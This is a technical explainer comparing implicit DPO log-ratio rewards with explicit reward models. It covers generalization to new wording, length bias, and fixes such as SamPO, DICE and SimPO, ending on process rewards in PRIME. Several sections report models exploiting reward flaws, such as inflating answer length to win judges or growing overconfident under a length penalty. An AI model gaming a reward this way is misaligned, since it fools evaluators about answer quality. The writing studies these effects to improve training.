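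Xia and colleagues still report one useful result, from a set of planning puzzles. As they increased the number of attempts each reward could choose from, the explicit model's choices kept improving, while the implicit reward's choices eventually got worse. As with a wide search over text, more candidates give an inaccurate reward more chances to pick a bad one.

### What one training step changes

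To isolate the effect of the reward type, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same starting model, on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The models differed only in whether the score came from an added output layer or from the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's.

They first derived how training on one comparison changes the reward of another answer. To simplify the algebra, they trained only the network's final layer. In an explicit model, this layer is the vector that turns a state into a score, and in an implicit model it is the set of token vectors that turn a state into next-token probabilities.

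For the explicit model, a small training step gives

change in reward = η × g × state(new answer) · [ state(preferred) − state(rejected) ].

Here η is the learning rate, g is larger when the model currently ranks the training pair badly, and the dot is an inner product. An answer's reward rises if its state resembles the preferred answer's state more than the rejected one's. Because the formula compares states, not words, training on "certainly" should carry over to "yes", and vice versa, if the network represents them in similar ways.

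For the implicit reward, the step gives

change in reward = η × g × β² × [ S(preferred) − S(rejected) ].

To compute S for a training answer, take every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answer. For each pairing, multiply the inner product of the states just before the two tokens by a coefficient ρ, then add everything up. The coefficient is

ρ = match − P(new token in the training answer's context) − P(training token in the new answer's context) + overlap.

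The match term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the product of each token's probabilities in the two contexts, summed over all possible tokens. When the two tokens match, ρ is positive and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. When they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

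A single-token example makes this easier to see. A model answers a question with one of four tokens, and we train it to prefer "yes" to "no". Suppose that the state before the answer has length one, and that one coordinate of the state after the answer records agreement, at 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "certainly", −0.9 for "nope" and −1 for "no". The explicit model's states agree on every other coordinate, where we set them to zero. Leaving out the constants in front, the changes are:

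| Answer | Probability before the step | In the training pair? | Change, implicit | Change, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | Preferred | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| no | 0.3 | Rejected | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| certainly | 0.1 | No | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| nope | 0.1 | No | −0.2 | −1.8 |

The explicit model learns something about "certainly" and "nope" from a comparison that contains neither. The implicit reward is the same for both words because the step changes only the vectors for "yes" and "no". The other two tokens lose a little probability because "yes" gains slightly more than "no" loses.

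### Unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It assumes that:

- the network's internal states stay fixed, so training changes only the final layer;
- every answer in the training data is one token long;
- both kinds of reward are able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the implicit reward's reference model is the starting model.

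The test pairs then consist of single tokens that never appeared as answers in training. By the theorem, both rewards end up fitting the training data perfectly, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout because every such pair is a tie, as with "certainly" and "nope".

The explicit model may do better, depending on its internal states. Training moves its score towards the direction that separates the preferred training answers from the rejected ones by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks at least the test pairs that this direction ranks correctly. There could be very few such pairs if the network's states don't reflect the meaning of the answers.

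These assumptions are restrictive, since real answers contain hundreds of tokens, most of which also appear in the training data, and real training changes the whole network. Im and Li, whose paper Razin and colleagues discuss, proved under similar conditions that implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the answers stay the same, so the difficulty in Razin and colleagues' theorem comes entirely from new answers.

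Razin and colleagues therefore trained the full networks in their experiments. The simplest experiment used statements from the Persona dataset that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four short answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, then tested them on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

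Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly on new and old statements. On the reworded answers, the explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the implicit rewards' accuracy was only 0.019 on new statements and 0.022 on old ones. Consistent with the theory, the widest-margin direction in the explicit models' starting networks already ranked all the reworded pairs correctly when those networks were instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them when they were base models.

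An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards must have learned a misleading cue, which may be the word "My". Half of the disagreeing answers in training began with "My" and none of the agreeing ones did, but both of the reworded agreeing answers begin with it. Training would have made that opening less likely, which lowers the log-ratio of any answer that starts with it. The implicit rewards still failed to recognize meaning, but the experiment may exaggerate how badly an implicit reward does on an ordinary paraphrase.

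### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then used more realistic data and six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and another on 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems.

For the chat-trained rewards, they tested new wording by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers with as few of the original words as possible, or translate them into French or Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases they checked by hand, 39 kept the original meaning. To test new subjects, they used comparisons about mathematics and code. For the mathematics-trained rewards, they tested new wording with the mathematics part of RewardBench, and new subjects with chat and code.

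These are the average accuracies over the six models, in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

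The explicit models did better with new wording in both cases. They were also 10.6 points ahead on held-out chat comparisons from the same source. Razin and colleagues argue that these comparisons are a mild test of new wording, because they resemble the training examples in meaning but use different words.

The separate chat results fit the formula for ρ surprisingly well. The explicit models led by 10.8 points on English paraphrases, but by only 2.9 points on French translations and 5.0 on Spanish ones. Under the formula, the implicit reward is most at risk from words that could have replaced the ones in the training data, such as those in a paraphrase. A French word is so unlikely in an English sentence that training on the English should hardly affect its probability in either direction. If the implicit reward's accuracy depended only on how familiar the words were, translation should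 have hurt it more than paraphrasing did.

On new subjects, however, the chat-trained implicit rewards were 9.9 points more accurate than the explicit models, mostly because of two tests. On RewardBench's mathematics comparisons, they scored 73.7% and the explicit models 51.3%, which is close to guessing. On code, they scored 83.0% and the explicit models 75.4%. The two were level on RewardMATH. These results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that implicit rewards fail on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for them and leave that to future work.

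On chat, both kinds of mathematics-trained reward scored slightly below 50%, so neither had learned anything useful about it. On code, the implicit rewards again did better, scoring 74.0% compared with 60.4% for the explicit ones.

The two training sets also produced opposite results on RewardBench's mathematics comparisons. Implicit rewards scored 73.7% after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics, while explicit models scored 51.3% and 98.8%, respectively. Models this small seem unlikely to have learned to check mathematics almost perfectly from 1,000 examples. The correct and incorrect solutions probably also differ in some consistent stylistic way that the explicit models learned to detect. If so, part of their advantage came from a superficial cue too, but one that carried over from the training set to the test.

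These results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on held-out data from the same source, possibly because of differences in training. Razin and colleagues made five passes over a small dataset, until both kinds of reward ranked more than 99.3% of the training pairs correctly. This makes the comparison fair, because neither reward had fitted the data better. But developers usually train reward models for a single pass to avoid this sort of overfitting, so the size of the gaps may differ in ordinary practice. The pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B when Razin and colleagues varied the learning rate and β.

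Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between each reward's scores for the two answers in a pair, relative to the overall spread of its scores. The explicit models had larger gaps throughout, for example 1.01 compared with 0.81 on held-out chat data. Earlier theoretical work found that a reward with little variation makes reinforcement learning slow, so larger gaps could help training. However, large gaps don't always mean accurate rankings. On RewardBench's mathematics comparisons, the chat-trained explicit models had an average gap of 1.09 but ranked the answers barely better than chance.

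### Other possible causes

An explicit reward model scores an answer from only the final hidden state, while a log-ratio also depends on the earlier states. Those states might make the log-ratio less accurate, since they are computed from only part of the answer. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on all the intermediate states as well. They also trained implicit rewards without a reference model, in case subtracting the reference log-probability caused the accuracy gap. Neither change removed the gap.

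The second test is relevant to the RMGAP results. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability can discard useful knowledge, as in the terse definition example. But in these experiments, a reward based only on the fine-tuned model's log-probability also did worse than an explicit reward model.

In another variant, Razin and colleagues gave the model a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and trained it to say "Yes" or "No". The reward was the probability of "Yes". After training on chat, this reward was 71.4% accurate on data from the same source, 66.6% on new wording and 61.6% on new subjects. These figures are much closer to the explicit models' than to the implicit rewards', so the use of token probabilities isn't itself the problem. In this variant, the model computes the probability after reading the whole answer, and always for the same token, "Yes".

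### Checking and generating

A different explanation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. An explicit reward model only has to check answers. An implicit reward comes from a model that also generates answers, so training it to recognize correct answers seems to mean training it to produce them too. If that is harder to learn, the implicit reward should be less accurate.

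Razin and colleagues trace suggestions of this kind to several earlier papers. They describe a related argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) that DPO usually does worse than RLHF because many practical tasks are easier to check than to perform. In RLHF, the developer first trains a checker and then uses it to train the generator, while in DPO the developer trains the generator directly.

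Razin and colleagues reply that a log-ratio can recognize correct answers even if the model almost never produces one. For example, one can build a model from the reference model by increasing the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Every correct answer then has a higher log-ratio than every incorrect one.

The factor doesn't need to be large. Suppose the reference model answers correctly with probability one in a trillion. If fine-tuning multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 148, every correct answer's log-ratio will be about 5 higher than every incorrect answer's, but the fine-tuned model's chance of answering correctly will still be only about one in 7 billion.

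Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but computer scientists know of no efficient method for finding one in every graph. The researchers generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with ten points, and paired a valid route with an invalid one for each graph. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B, a small open model.

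| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training graphs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test graphs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct routes generated | – | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one. When Razin and colleagues had its underlying model write one route for each graph, none were correct. This shows that a model can learn to check routes without learning to generate them.

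This is a good reply to the claim about ranking accuracy, but it doesn't answer Swamy and colleagues' argument about DPO and RLHF, which concerns the quality of the models that the two methods produce. A model that ranks routes almost perfectly can be an excellent reward but is useless as an assistant if it can't write a route itself. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between checking and generating may still explain why DPO sometimes produces worse models.

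The mathematical result also shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find it. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment was needed to test that, but it covers one artificial task with one small model. The test routes used the same ten numbers as the training routes, so the implicit reward was never tested on unfamiliar words. A log-ratio might still rank answers badly on a task where they are hard to produce and a correct one can be worded in many ways, and this experiment would not have detected that.

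## Why long answers can score higher

The log-ratio of an answer is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer has more terms. On average, the extra terms raise the score if the fine-tuned model wrote the text and lower it if the reference model did. Separately from this sum, people labelling data and language models judging results often prefer long answers.

### What each token adds

When the fine-tuned model writes an answer, it draws each token from its own distribution. The average log-ratio of the next token is then

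Σ tuned(token) × log( tuned(token) / ref(token) ),

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. This is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative, so the expected total can't fall as the text grows. When the reference model writes the text, the average per token is −KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned), so the expected total can't rise.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. At every position, the fine-tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the reference model gives each 0.5. Every A adds 0.182 to the log-ratio and every B subtracts 0.223. The expected totals depend on how often A appears:

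| Source of the text | Share of A | Per token | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | −0.020 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Halfway between the two | 55% | 0.000 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 60% | +0.020 | +2.0 | +8.1 |
| A writer who uses A even more | 70% | +0.061 | +6.1 | +24.3 |

Scores for individual texts vary around these averages, but a random 400-token text from the fine-tuned model still outscores a random 100-token one about 91% of the time. Both are meaningless strings of two symbols, so the longer one isn't better.

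The log-ratio doesn't reward length in general, however. For text from any source, the average gain per token is

KL(source ‖ reference) − KL(source ‖ fine-tuned),

so length helps only if the text is closer to the fine-tuned model's writing than to the reference model's. Text with 70% As gains three times as fast as the fine-tuned model's own text because it exaggerates the habit that fine-tuning introduced.

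Fine-tuning can also teach a model to be brief, which can make longer answers score lower. In the "It is Paris" example, fine-tuning raised the probability of stopping after "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.80, so stopping there adds 2.08 to the log-ratio. Continuing subtracts 1.50, because the combined probability of all other tokens fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The difference of 3.58 is as much as 180 average tokens add in the two-token example. The fine-tuned model's average gain at that point is still positive because it usually stops there.

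If training reaches its optimum, the sum also has a limit. The log-ratio then equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, no answer can have a log-ratio above 10, whatever its length. At 0.020 per token, the fine-tuned model's answers would reach that limit on average after about 500 tokens, so the two models' distributions would have to become more alike in longer answers. If log-ratios keep rising with length, either the training reward favours length or the model isn't optimal for the reward its developer intended.

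### Preferences for length in data and judges

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the length of answers in two datasets that people labelled. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of 5% and 8% are small, but any explicit or implicit reward trained on such comparisons can learn that longer is better.

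Separately, judges can favor longer answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that compared 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. The win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the models' answers. Such a preference can make a wordy model look better than it is, though it doesn't make the answers longer.

### Length growth in DPO

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on each dataset, then sampled 256 answers from each trained model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as those in the training data. Lower values of β, which let the model move further from its reference, produced longer answers.

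Park and colleagues also measured how the implicit reward depends on length. The two had little or no correlation on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the reward on the DPO model's own answers. They interpret this as a failure on unfamiliar text, similar to the over-optimization of explicit reward models.

Summing over tokens would produce at least some of this pattern, because each token in a model's own answers adds to the log-ratio on average. In a mixture of equal numbers of 100-token and 400-token texts from the two-token model, length would explain about 48% of the variation, even though nobody had expressed a preference for length. That figure depends on invented probabilities, but the example shows that a strong correlation doesn't prove that the model learned to value length.

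The arithmetic doesn't explain why the model's answers became longer, because DPO never scores what the model writes during training. The growth must come from how the model generalized from the training pairs, and the data's small preference for longer answers is an obvious possible cause.

To limit the growth, Park and colleagues added a charge of α per token to the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The new loss is

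loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio(preferred) − log-ratio(rejected) ] + α × [ length(preferred) − length(rejected) ] ).

At the start of training, with α at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the argument of σ, which lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

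The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data, and at the same β the penalty had no statistically significant effect on win rates. Penalized models trained with a low β wrote answers as long as those of unpenalized models trained with β at 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20% better on dialogues and 15% better on summaries.

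The course of training also suggests that longer answers inflated ordinary DPO's win rate. On the dialogues, its answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and its win rate peaked at the same time. The penalized model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers. They tested only one small model and note that the effect may differ at other scales.

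### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Another remedy is to sum over the same number of tokens in both answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) propose SamPO, a version of DPO that does this, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. If the preferred answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SamPO picks 100 tokens at random from the longer answer and uses only their log-ratios. If the log-ratios average 0.020 per token in both answers, ordinary DPO would put the longer one 6.0 ahead, while the expected difference under SamPO is zero. Averaged over the random choice, each answer's sum equals its mean log-ratio per token times the length of the shorter answer.

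To show that length affects DPO, Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B separately on two sets of 27,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They averaged the model's scores on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Before this training, the average was 49.7%.

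| Training data | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The largest drop was in instruction following, where DPO on the second set cut the score from 37.2% to 6.0%. With SamPO, the score was 33.9%.

The collapse may happen because the reward is a sum over tokens. If the preferred answer is always the shorter one, a model can rank every pair correctly by making all text of this kind slightly less likely, because the longer answer then loses more in total. The model would learn nothing about quality this way, and its writing could get worse. This shortcut fails when both answers have the same number of tokens, because the same small loss on every token cancels out. If this explanation is right, summing over tokens lets DPO exploit length in either direction, depending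 on the data.

Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why DPO favours long answers, arguing that a longer preferred answer gets too high a reward and that such pairs then contribute more to the gradient. This is only partly right, because although a long answer contributes more terms, DPO gives a pair less weight when the preferred answer already has the higher reward. With β at 0.1, the 6.0 lead in the example above reduces the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.35. If the shorter answer were the preferred one, the weight would be 0.65.

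They also compared several methods trained on all of UltraFeedback. The table shows the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 in tokens and the length-adjusted win rate in percent.

| Training | Tulu 2 13B, length | Tulu 2 13B, win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct, length | Llama 3 8B Instruct, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
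| DPO with averaged log-ratios | 283 | 14.5 | – | – |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |

DPO made Tulu's answers 42% longer but didn't change the length of Llama's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's extensive earlier training, which included both RLHF and DPO. SamPO had the best length-adjusted win rates in the table, but it still made Tulu's answers 29% longer. This growth can't come from comparing unequal numbers of tokens, so the data must have contributed to it in some other way.

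### Labelling new answers with the log-ratio

DPO trains on fixed data, so its implicit reward isn't used to score the model's own answers, where length matters most. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, a form of iterative DPO that does use the implicit reward to label the model's own answers. A model already trained with DPO writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become a new preference pair. The next round of DPO usually mixes these pairs with some of the original preference data.

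When a log-ratio chose among the model's own answers in the first round, with the checkpoint before DPO as the reference, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters (very roughly 170 words) longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to annotators who prefer verbose answers, but they also found that preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback, the original training data, were almost balanced in length. Summing the log-ratio over tokens is a plausible reason for the length gap, although the model may also have magnified a slight preference in the data.

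Chen and colleagues correct the scores before choosing the pairs:

corrected reward = β × log-ratio − α × number of characters.

They search for the α that brings the average length difference between preferred and rejected answers as close to zero as possible. An α of 0.023 changed the difference from 1,031 characters to −21. The table shows Zephyr-7B's results after one round of training on only the new pairs. Before this round, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

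| Penalty α | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |

Without the penalty, the new labels hardly improved the win rate adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers. Doubling the penalty shortened the answers so much that the raw win rate fell below its starting value of 10.7%. When half of the training pairs came from the original data, the same penalty raised the adjusted win rate from 15.9% to 19.0% but lowered the raw rate from 19.1% to 17.7%, so the reward without the penalty would have looked better on raw win rate alone.

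After two rounds of the full method, adjusted win rates rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond three rounds.

They also compared the implicit reward's preferences with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of the model's answers, and the two agreed on 69.8%. An explicit reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed with GPT-4o on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. These figures may overstate the implicit reward's advantage, because the pairs came from the dataset that DICE built by choosing the answers with the largest gap in its own scores.

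### Averaging over tokens

Dividing by length seems a simpler solution. *SimPO* (2024) does this and also drops the reference model, so the reward is β times the answer's average log-probability per token:

reward = (β / length) × log P(answer | prompt).

This method subtracts nothing, so it has to correct a plain sum of log-probabilities, which falls as text gets longer. Suppose a preferred answer has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. The averages rank the pair correctly, but the totals are −400 and −120, so the rejected answer scores higher when the method uses the sum. To reverse this by changing only the preferred answer, training would have to raise its average above −0.3.

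*SimPO* reports that the model wrote longer and worse answers when the score was not divided by length. The undivided score favours short text, but many preferred answers are long, so training has to inflate the probability of long text to put them ahead.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes two other features of the method. The loss subtracts a fixed margin from the preferred answer's lead, which encourages a larger gap between the two rewards. The reward is also meant to rank answers by how likely the model is to generate them, which DPO's log-ratio often fails to do. This ranking is exact only for answers of equal length. In the example above, the preferred answer has a higher average log-probability but a far lower total probability.

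One can also average the log-ratios over tokens, as in the table of Lu and colleagues' results. This removes the steady gain per token, but it also penalizes useful additions. "It is Paris" has a log-ratio of 4.89 over four tokens, an average of 1.22. If a correct second sentence added 6 over 12 tokens, the total would rise to 10.89 but the average would fall to 0.68. An average also no longer matches the KL-penalized objective, where the reward corresponds to the sum.

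In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to averaged log-probabilities. They conjecture that, for some coherent text, each token becomes easier to predict on average as the text gets longer. Their measurements on UltraFeedback show this trend for Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. If the first 50 tokens of an answer average −2 and the next 150 average −1, the whole answer averages −1.25, which is higher than the average for its first 50 tokens alone. Gupta and colleagues argue that, because training lowers the average for rejected answers, a model can reduce the loss by ending poor answers early, without learning what was wrong with them.

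Although the rejected answers are fixed texts, training could raise the probability of the end marker partway through one, which would make the rest of that answer less likely. If long coherent text is easier to predict per token, it would also get a higher average score, so averaging over tokens would not make the score neutral about length.

When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO on Anthropic's dialogues, its answers averaged 14.8 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. One answer was just "Sure!", where the preferred answer had offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to those of the model before preference training in 78.9% of comparisons, so judges don't always reward length. SimPO's summaries averaged 31.9 tokens and won only 33.3% of comparisons. But averaging doesn't always shorten answers. With Tulu 2 13B, SimPO increased the average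 length from 262 to 336 tokens.

Gupta and colleagues' remedy acts on the end marker directly. For each answer that is shorter than the longest one for the same prompt, they add a penalty proportional to

P(end marker where the answer stops) × number of tokens by which it is shorter.

The end-marker penalty discourages the model from stopping early. A stronger penalty gave longer answers, and a moderate one gave the best balance of win rate and length. In tests starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the full method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 49.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.7% for SimPO. The full method also learns from several good and bad answers at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. After three rounds with newly generated answers, the raw win rate was 60.3% and the length-adjusted rate was 52.2%, which suggests that longer answers accounted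 for some of the raw score.

### Length bias in explicit reward models

Lu and colleagues describe the dependence on length as a drawback unique to DPO, because an explicit reward model gives each answer a single number. Such a model doesn't sum over tokens, but its score can still depend on length.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five explicit reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a wordier version of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

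All five models showed a statistically significant difference between the two versions, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answers, yet it usually scored the wordy correct answers above the incorrect ones. Several newer models were more likely to score an incorrect answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

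Explicit reward models therefore learn length bias from their data, and different data can reverse it. A log-ratio trained on the same comparisons can learn the same bias. Unlike an explicit reward model, the log-ratio also gains per token on text that resembles the fine-tuned model's. This gain can occur without a length preference in the data, and it is largest where a reward is most useful, such as when choosing among a model's own answers. DICE's uncorrected labels show that this gain can be large in practice, although no experiment described here separates it cleanly from a learned preference for length.

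To reduce length bias in reward models, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a model's internal states for wordy and concise correct answers, then removed that direction from the state before computing the score. This greatly reduced the bias without making the models less accurate on ordinary answers. A similar correction is less straightforward for a log-ratio because it depends on the states at every token, not just the last.

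### Moving the bias elsewhere

A length correction can succeed at shortening answers and still make them worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against an explicit reward model from Skywork. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting with four random seeds. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but other things changed too:

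| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The model became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

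Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that when a correction removes one way of earning reward, training exploits another that is correlated with it. Reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, and a length penalty further favors dropping caveats because they take up tokens. A length penalty could also increase flattery. In 14,375 responses by eight models to people describing personal conflicts, responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on the measure of flattery.

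The experiment used an explicit reward model, so it is evidence about length penalties and not about log-ratios themselves. But Park and colleagues' per-token penalty and DICE's per-character penalty have the same form as the experiment's penalty and could have the same side effects.

Ordinary tests of a reward can miss these failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that estimates the relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, measured on pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models all gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Best-of-N selection compares only answers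 to the same prompt, so this remaining bias can affect it.

They also prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference model and have identical test results, but training leads to a different outcome in each. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had gone without another taking its place. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two reference models, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers.

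## Training a model on another model's log-ratio

Training optimizes a reward more strongly than choosing among finished answers does, because the model learns to produce whatever scores highest. Log-ratios have still produced large gains in mathematics and programming, mostly when they came from models already trained on correct answers. But in several of the same experiments, accuracy fell when a model optimized the log-ratio too far.

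### Step rewards from right and wrong answers

A long solution can go wrong at any step, and a single score for the finished answer doesn't show where. A process reward model scores every step, but training one normally requires a label for each one. One way to produce these labels automatically is to have a model complete the solution several times from each step and count how many completions reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight completions per step, labelling one solution takes 80 completions.

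Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost by using β times the log-ratio as the reward for a whole solution. They train it on solutions marked right or wrong. One version uses the loss

−log σ(β × log-ratio) for a correct solution, and −log(1 − σ(β × log-ratio)) for an incorrect one.

After training, a step's reward is β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Yuan and colleagues justify this with a formula for partial solutions:

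β × log-ratio(text so far) = β × log( average of e^(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations ).

In the earlier three-answer example, where β is 1, answers A and B share a first token with a log-ratio of −0.53. After that token, the reference model continues to A 62.5% of the time and to B 37.5% of the time, and the answers' log-ratios are −1.03 and −0.03. Weighted by these probabilities, the exponentials of the two log-ratios average 0.59. The logarithm of 0.59 is −0.53, so the formula gives the first token's log-ratio. This value lies between the weighted average of the two log-ratios, −0.65, and the higher one, −0.03. Yuan and colleagues prove that the value always lies between the average and the best case. They see this as an advantage, because the average undervalues a good step when the model often fails to finish the solution, and the best case overvalues a bad step.

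However, the formula holds for any two models, even if neither was trained on labels, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one. The partial sums are informative about correctness only because the training labels were informative about it.

The same arithmetic limits how high correct solutions can score on average. Over samples from the reference model, e^(log-ratio) averages exactly 1. If the reference model solves a problem 45% of the time, the average log-ratio of its correct solutions can't exceed log(1/0.45), or 0.80. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the average reward for those solutions can't exceed 0.04. Incorrect solutions can score far below zero, so on problems like this the reward has to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions mainly by giving the incorrect ones low scores.

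Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated the training data, writing eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. The trained reward was then used to choose among three different models' solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, with each solution judged by its lowest-scoring step. This avoids the steady gain that summing over tokens can give long text. Choosing with the implicit rewards worked better than choosing with the paper's own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling completions. Math-Shepherd's data collection takes about 39 times as much computation as training a reward on whole solutions. Adding its step labels to the implicit reward did not improve results further.

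Leaving out the reference model made little or no difference to accuracy when the reward started from a strong model such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, although the derivation requires subtracting the reference model's log-probability. Learning to rank solutions didn't generally teach the models to solve problems. Only the variant that was worst at ranking solutions became better at writing them. Similarly, in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, a model ranked routes almost perfectly but couldn't produce one.

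### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these step rewards in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, repeats the following loop:

1. The model in training writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program marks each solution right or wrong.
3. The marks update the implicit reward model, which started as a copy of the same fine-tuned model.
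4. Each token receives credit from its own and later log-ratios, and from the final mark. Both are measured against the other solutions to the same problem.
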